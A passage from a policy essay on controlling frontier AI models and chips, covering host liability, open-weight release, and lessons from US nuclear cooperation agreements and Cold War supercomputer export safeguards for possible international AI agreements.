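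Some recipients, such as an allied government's testing institute, may need the weights themselves. A developer could give each recipient a slightly different version so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. The differences wouldn't prove that a recipient had kept its promise, and a skilled thief might disguise them. But they would give each recipient a reason to guard its copy, since it could no longer blame a leak on someone else.

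### Checks on customers and liability for hosts

Customer checks are the main defence against distillation, but they are difficult. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider that investigated only its heaviest users would miss the campaign, so it has to look for accounts that share payment details or send similar questions in a coordinated way. It also has to make its resellers do the same, since a reseller that forwards requests may hide thousands of users behind a single account.

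Such checks can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they cannot prevent it entirely, because every useful answer is also potential training data. A developer can keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but this also denies access to honest customers.

Once the weights are public, the host is the only party the law can still easily reach. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese technology report, counts ten or more outside companies offering K3. Some only forward requests, but several, including the American companies Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the model on their own or rented hardware. Analysts told Reuters that few customers are likely to run such a large model themselves because of the cost. Rules for hosts would therefore affect most people who use K3.

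The law could require hosts to check their large customers, keep records, and block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. If a host ignored these duties and a customer caused serious harm, the host could be liable for part of the damage. That would give hosts a reason to add safeguards that the developer left out, much as Anthropic adds classifiers to its own models. The law would need to limit liability to carelessness, because if hosts had to pay for every crime their customers committed, only the largest companies could afford the risk.

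This would hinder a criminal who rents computing power much more than it would hinder an army. The researchers who built ChatBIT would not have rented a monitored service in California, and any government can afford three servers. Hosts in countries without such a law would also compete for customers who don't want to be checked. As models become more efficient, more people will be able to run a capable one at home or in an office, where there is no host to regulate.

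### The case for open release

A company that downloads a model can use it without sending confidential data to a supplier, and nobody else can switch it off. The second advantage became clearer after Fable 5 disappeared overnight in June. Independent researchers can study the weights directly, find flaws and test improvements, which they cannot do through an API. Hosts can also compete to offer the same model at a lower price.

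Publishing weights is often good business as well. Webster and Xu report that Moonshot opened its later models because its first, a closed model, was poorly received. American developers face the same incentives. If the US government barred them from publishing, customers who wanted open weights could turn to Moonshot or Alibaba, and China would gain influence over the models that the rest of the world builds on. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks.

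The main argument against publishing weights is that it can't be undone. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a new classifier for every user. Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but it could not make anyone delete the old one, and users who have a model's weights can often train its safeguards out. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when a model can do little harm beyond what existing open models already allow, and weakest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability.

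A waiting period could help tell the two apart. Developers would first offer a new model as a hosted service, let independent testers examine it, and publish the weights if the testers found no serious new danger. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and used the interval to prepare other companies to run it. Thoroughly testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would probably take longer. A government could require such testing only of developers within its jurisdiction.

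## Nuclear and supercomputer agreements, and proposals to copy them for AI

A government usually needs help from foreign governments to bind companies under their jurisdiction. The United States has sought that help through nuclear cooperation agreements since the 1950s. From the 1980s it also made some foreign buyers of supercomputers accept guards, usage logs and audits. Several proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear model, in which a country gets access to a technology and accepts limits on its use.

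### What a nuclear partner promises

An American company may not export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel unless the recipient's government has a "123 agreement" with Washington, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States has concluded more than 20 of these with individual governments, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. Unless the President grants an exemption, an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must meet nine conditions:

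- International safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to detect diversion, apply permanently to whatever the United States supplies.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also applies safeguards to the rest of the country's nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
- The country does not use the supplies for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
- If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the supplies back.
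- It does not pass them on without American consent.
- It protects the material physically.
- It obtains approval before enriching or reprocessing the material. Enrichment concentrates the uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, so either can produce material for a bomb.
- It obtains approval for where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
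- The same conditions apply to anything it builds with sensitive American nuclear technology.

Several of these duties extend to what the recipient makes with American supplies. If a partner produces plutonium in an American-supplied reactor, it needs American approval to reprocess that plutonium and may have to hand it over if it tests a nuclear weapon. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States similarly claimed authority over model weights trained abroad on American chips. The chip rules have no equivalent of the safeguards that cover a country's whole nuclear programme. A comparable duty for AI would require Malaysia, for example, to declare data centres that use Huawei chips as well as those that use Nvidia chips.

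In return, the partner becomes eligible to buy. The agreement does not guarantee a sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a US agency, still licenses exports. But most agreements last 30 years, so a country can rely on one when planning a reactor. The President must send the text to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to review it.

If a partner without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or seriously violates its safeguards, the United States must stop nuclear exports to it. The President can waive this if he decides that a cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger American security, though Congress can overrule him by joint resolution. The right to demand the supplies back is harder to use, because a government that has just tested a bomb may refuse and reactors are hard to remove.

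Washington can also give its consent in advance. Until 1988, Japan needed US approval for each plan to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A revised agreement then gave Japan consent for 30 years. This made planning much easier for Japan, but the United States lost the chance to reconsider each shipment.

### India's test and the UAE's stricter promise

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how a promise of peaceful use could fail. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that India called the test "a peaceful nuclear explosion", but American intelligence analysts saw it as a major step in a secret weapons programme. The promise left India room to argue that an explosion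 could be peaceful, and Canada and the United States had no inspectors with the power to settle that question before the test.

In 1978 Congress tightened the law by making IAEA safeguards on a country's whole nuclear programme a condition of American nuclear cooperation. It also required exports to stop if the country tested a nuclear device. The present conditions rule out any nuclear explosive device, so a partner can no longer rely on India's argument that its test was peaceful.

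India still got an agreement in 2008, although it had tested weapons again in 1998 and remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Congress had passed a law in 2006 that let the President waive several of the usual requirements. India even obtained consent to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors, provided that it built a new facility for this under IAEA safeguards, where American officials may inspect the physical protection. A government that expects to become strategically important could conclude that it can wait out a penalty.

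The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went much further than the law required in its 2009 agreement. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel anywhere on its territory, even with material from other suppliers. It also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license exports. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider powers to look for what a government has not declared, whereas under an ordinary safeguards agreement they can in practice check only what it has declared. If the UAE breaks its promise not to enrich or reprocess, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied.

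American officials hoped other countries would copy these terms, which a State Department spokesman called "the gold standard". In 2013 the Obama administration decided not to insist on them everywhere. Vietnam's 2014 agreement mentions only an intention, in the preamble, to rely on the international market for fuel. The UAE probably gave up little by making its promise, because a country with a few reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can build an enrichment plant. A country with a larger nuclear industry, or one that wanted to keep a weapons option, would give up more.

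### Guards and logs for supercomputers

Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could make them by the early 1980s. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan negotiated in 1984 to control exports to countries other than the United States, Japan and Canada. Japan created a similar system. American manufacturers complained that Tokyo enforced it less strictly and let Japanese companies sell where American ones could not. The Wisconsin Project, a campaign group that published *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, considered Japan's controls just as strict.

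The two governments updated their arrangement in June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Buyers in countries that posed a proliferation concern, such as those outside the NPT, had to accept strict safeguards, and the United States and Japan would consult each other before each sale to them. That made it harder for a buyer to use one supplier's offer to get easier terms from the other.

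BIS's predecessor published a menu of more than 30 safeguards in Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Officials chose from it for each licence. The buyer then signed a plan accepting the chosen conditions, and the export control authorities in its own country certified the plan. The menu included:

| Subject | What the buyer could have to accept |
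|---|---|
| Use | Only approved work, and no resale, move or change of users without permission |
| Supervision | Security staff at the computer, guided by the exporter's representatives on site or close at hand |
| Programs | Certification of each program before it could use the machine's full resources |
| Records | Daily checks of the usage logs, which staff kept for at least a year, and monthly reports |
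| Audits | A quarterly audit by a consultant whom both governments had approved and the buyer paid |
| Inspection | A visit by US officials or the exporter at least once a year, at short notice |
| Maintenance | All repairs by the exporter, which also controlled the spare parts |

Security staff could stop a running program and examine its output. Inspectors could read users' source code, and the operating system could record how each program behaved so that staff could spot one that did not match its description. A university that had declared weather research would have had trouble secretly running missile calculations. If the buyer broke the conditions, the United States could suspend the licence and withhold spare parts, which was a serious penalty because only the maker could repair the machine.

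The paperwork could also reach the US government without passing through the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the early 2000s, says that when a plan needed government certification, the buyer took it to its own government, which gave it to the US embassy. The exporter could explain the procedure but was not allowed to handle the signed plan. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the buyer sent its allegedly false records to the seller.

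The same guidance required applicants to identify anyone who would use the computer remotely, and a remote site sometimes had to sign its own addendum to the plan. BIS was therefore supervising remote users of licensed supercomputers about two decades before its general rule on rented AI chips.

### The two Crays for India

India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India might use it to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. Negotiators took a year to reach a tentative deal on safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987 India settled for the XMP-14 after being refused the more powerful XMP-24. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* described the deal as the first American sale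 of such an advanced computer to a non-Western country. An Indian minister assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same processors as the XMP-24.

The Cray supercomputer began work at NCMRWF, India's weather-forecasting centre, in March 1989. It stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The supervision seems to have had some effect. In 1992 the Times of India reported that staff had turned away scientists who wanted to use the machine for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The supercomputer's manufacturer, which had a commercial interest in looser licensing, later cited the report as evidence that safeguards worked. But the report covers only open requests, so it doesn't rule out a weapons program disguised as weather research.

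The second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had tried to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best machines. Fourteen customers had bought a Param, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

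American business groups blamed the delay for creating a competitor. Supporters of the controls replied that the dispute had slowed India's weapons work, and that India would not have had to build its own computer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere. Both arguments have some force. The United States delayed India by a few years but lost its supervision of what India did next, because U.S. officials could not inspect a Param. In 1996 an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore anyway, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

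### Why the supervision faded

Johnston explains that the early controls worked because supercomputers were large and few, and depended on their makers for support. In the late 1980s engineers found other ways to reach the same speed, such as combining many ordinary processors. By the 1990s desktop computers could match the supercomputers of the 1980s, and supervising every such machine on site would have made no sense.

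The government raised its limits as computers became faster. In 1993 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS, the 1991 definition, to 2,000. The 1996 rule let civilian buyers in China, India and Russia receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. By the early 2000s BIS required reports after delivery to such countries only for machines above 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1991 threshold. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, a 2006 Federal Register notice, then removed the section of the EAR devoted to high-performance computers. Some duties survived elsewhere, and in August 2026 the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still required safeguard plans for some of these machines.

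The United States loosened its controls partly because of technology, but also because the Soviet threat had gone and computer companies had lobbied hard for looser rules. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 report, suggested that countries such as China and India still could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS without restrictions from suppliers outside the United States. The United States had therefore relaxed some controls while it still had leverage over buyers.

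The looser rules also relied on exporters to judge their customers. Silicon Graphics sold several computers of about 4,500 MTOPS to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. The company said it had believed they were for environmental science, but the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives. The sale became public in 1997 because Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about it. A Hong Kong company also bought a Sun computer and passed it on to a Chinese weapons laboratory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*.

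AI chips could follow the same path. Nvidia's B300 has more than three times the H100's TPP, so a fixed limit on TPP will eventually cover ordinary hardware. But training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips in a few very large buildings. An AI version of the Cray safeguards could apply to those buildings and exempt small clusters, at least until developers need far fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Source code inspection would be harder to copy. A weather centre could tolerate it, but a cloud company would probably lose many of its thousands of commercial customers.

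### Three kinds of bargain for AI

Cullen O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Their main leverage would be control of the advanced chip supply. The proposal is a framework rather than a draft treaty, so governments would still have to negotiate who would inspect whom and how to treat a member that breaks its promises.

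*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt training above an agreed amount of computing. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The regime would limit how many chips companies make and who can use them, and track each chip in a global registry. Some enforcement would be automatic. With offline licensing, for example, a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new authorisation. Auditors would check supply chains and computing logs, and regulators could seize illicit chips or fine data centres.

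The paper predicts that better algorithms will make any fixed limit obsolete, as faster hardware did to the supercomputer limits. It suggests that experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when developers can reach the same performance with less computing. The supercomputer limits, by contrast, kept rising. Lower limits would bring smaller and smaller data centres under the regime, so the cost of checking them would grow.

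A narrower bargain would share benefits only with countries that accept particular limits. A government might promise to prevent unapproved training runs and protect its chips, and in return receive computing power, money or access to hosted models. If the government breaks its promise, the supplier can withdraw money or hosted access, but not chips it has delivered. Recipients would therefore prefer chips, especially after the United States cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

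| Bargain | Duties | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 agreement | Peaceful use, protection, consent before transfer or enrichment | IAEA inspectors | End of exports, demand for return |
| "Chips for Peace" | Domestic safety rules, benefit sharing, controls on outsiders | For members to negotiate | Probably loss of access to chips |
| Compute Pause Button | Limits on chip production, access and training | Chip registry, audits, computing logs | Automatic shutdown, seizure, fines |
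| Benefit sharing for limits | No unapproved large training runs, secure chips | Declared data centres and supplier records | Loss of computing power, money or model access |

An agreement between rivals would need the most demanding checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other, and deliberately leave out benefit sharing and enforcement. They conclude that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the more technical methods need years of research. They also worry that a government trying to cheat might spread training over many sites with as few as 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small data centres.

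### How well the nuclear model fits

The nuclear comparison works best for hardware. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, much as only a few countries enrich uranium, and inspectors can count the chips. Chip suppliers also keep leverage over buyers that want the next generation, although a reactor depends on its supplier more directly because it stops without fresh fuel.

| Nuclear duty | For chips | For model weights |
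|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Hard to check, since the same chips do civilian and military work | Harder, because a copy can run on private hardware |
| Accounting for all stock | Feasible if governments declare data centres and suppliers share records | No fixed stock, since anyone with the file can make more |
| Consent before transfer | Customs officers and the threat of lost supplies can help enforce it | Relies mostly on trust once the recipient can read the weights |
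| Consent before enrichment | Permission before a very large training run | Permission before further training, which may need few chips |
| Return | Possible, although old chips lose value | Pointless if the recipient keeps a copy |

Enrichment is a useful boundary in nuclear policy because a country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium itself. AI has no such clear boundary. A large training run is the closest equivalent, but it may produce a chatbot, a weapons tool or a model that can serve as both. A country that gives up large training runs also gives up the chance to compete in a valuable civilian industry, which is a much bigger sacrifice than the UAE made by promising not to enrich uranium.

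Nuclear controls also rely on warning time. Kerr and Nikitin explain that before approving certain reprocessing arrangements, American officials must give the greatest weight to whether they would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Officials would have some warning after chips were smuggled, because the buyer has to install them and then train a model, but almost none after weights were stolen, because a thief with enough chips could run them the same day. An AI agreement should therefore put more effort into preventing dangerous models from being copied than into discovering the copies.

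The largest gap is that no treaty body inspects AI data centres. The United States can demand safeguards in a 123 agreement because the IAEA already has inspectors, standard agreements and, in 146 cases, an Additional Protocol in force. For AI, BIS would have to use its own few officers abroad, and many governments that accept international inspectors would refuse American ones. A new agency would also take time. The IAEA began work in 1957, but the NPT, which obliges most countries to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, came into force only in 1970.

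### Whether such bargains are fair

The NPT recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. India has long rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and a similar AI agreement could draw the same complaint. The countries that already have the leading chip designers and AI developers would keep training frontier models, while the rest promised not to. The leading countries' companies would then gain profits and experience that make it even harder for others to catch up.

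Efforts to make an agreement easier to check could add to the grievance. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in verification. The government of an excluded country could fairly ask why inspectors' convenience should decide where the industry grows.

Supporters can reply that smaller countries would also suffer from an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack, so they gain from limits on dangerous models even if they never build one. This holds only if the limits also apply to the countries most likely to build such models. Supporters can also reply that signing is voluntary. The UAE accepted strict nuclear terms because it wanted the cooperation, and a country that rejects an AI agreement keeps its freedom of action. This second reply is weak where one or two countries control the supply, because a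 country that refuses to sign may get none.

Binding the suppliers is therefore the most convincing answer to the charge. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit chip production, which would first affect the companies that now dominate it, and a global ceiling on training would restrain American developers more than Brazilian ones. International inspectors could visit data centres in Virginia under the same rules as those in Johor. But the nuclear record gives recipients reason to doubt such promises. The NPT commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but it sets no deadline or penalty, and those states still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later.

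More modest changes could also help, such as giving recipient countries a vote on the limits, guaranteed supplies while they comply, and an independent body to hear their complaints before a supplier cuts them off. Suppliers would lose some freedom to act quickly, and might want an exception for emergencies. They would still have a practical reason to accept the other changes, because a buyer that finds the terms humiliating has more reason to develop its own technology. Cray's trade director told Auerbach in 1993 that the company's better product could not overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it used the machine.
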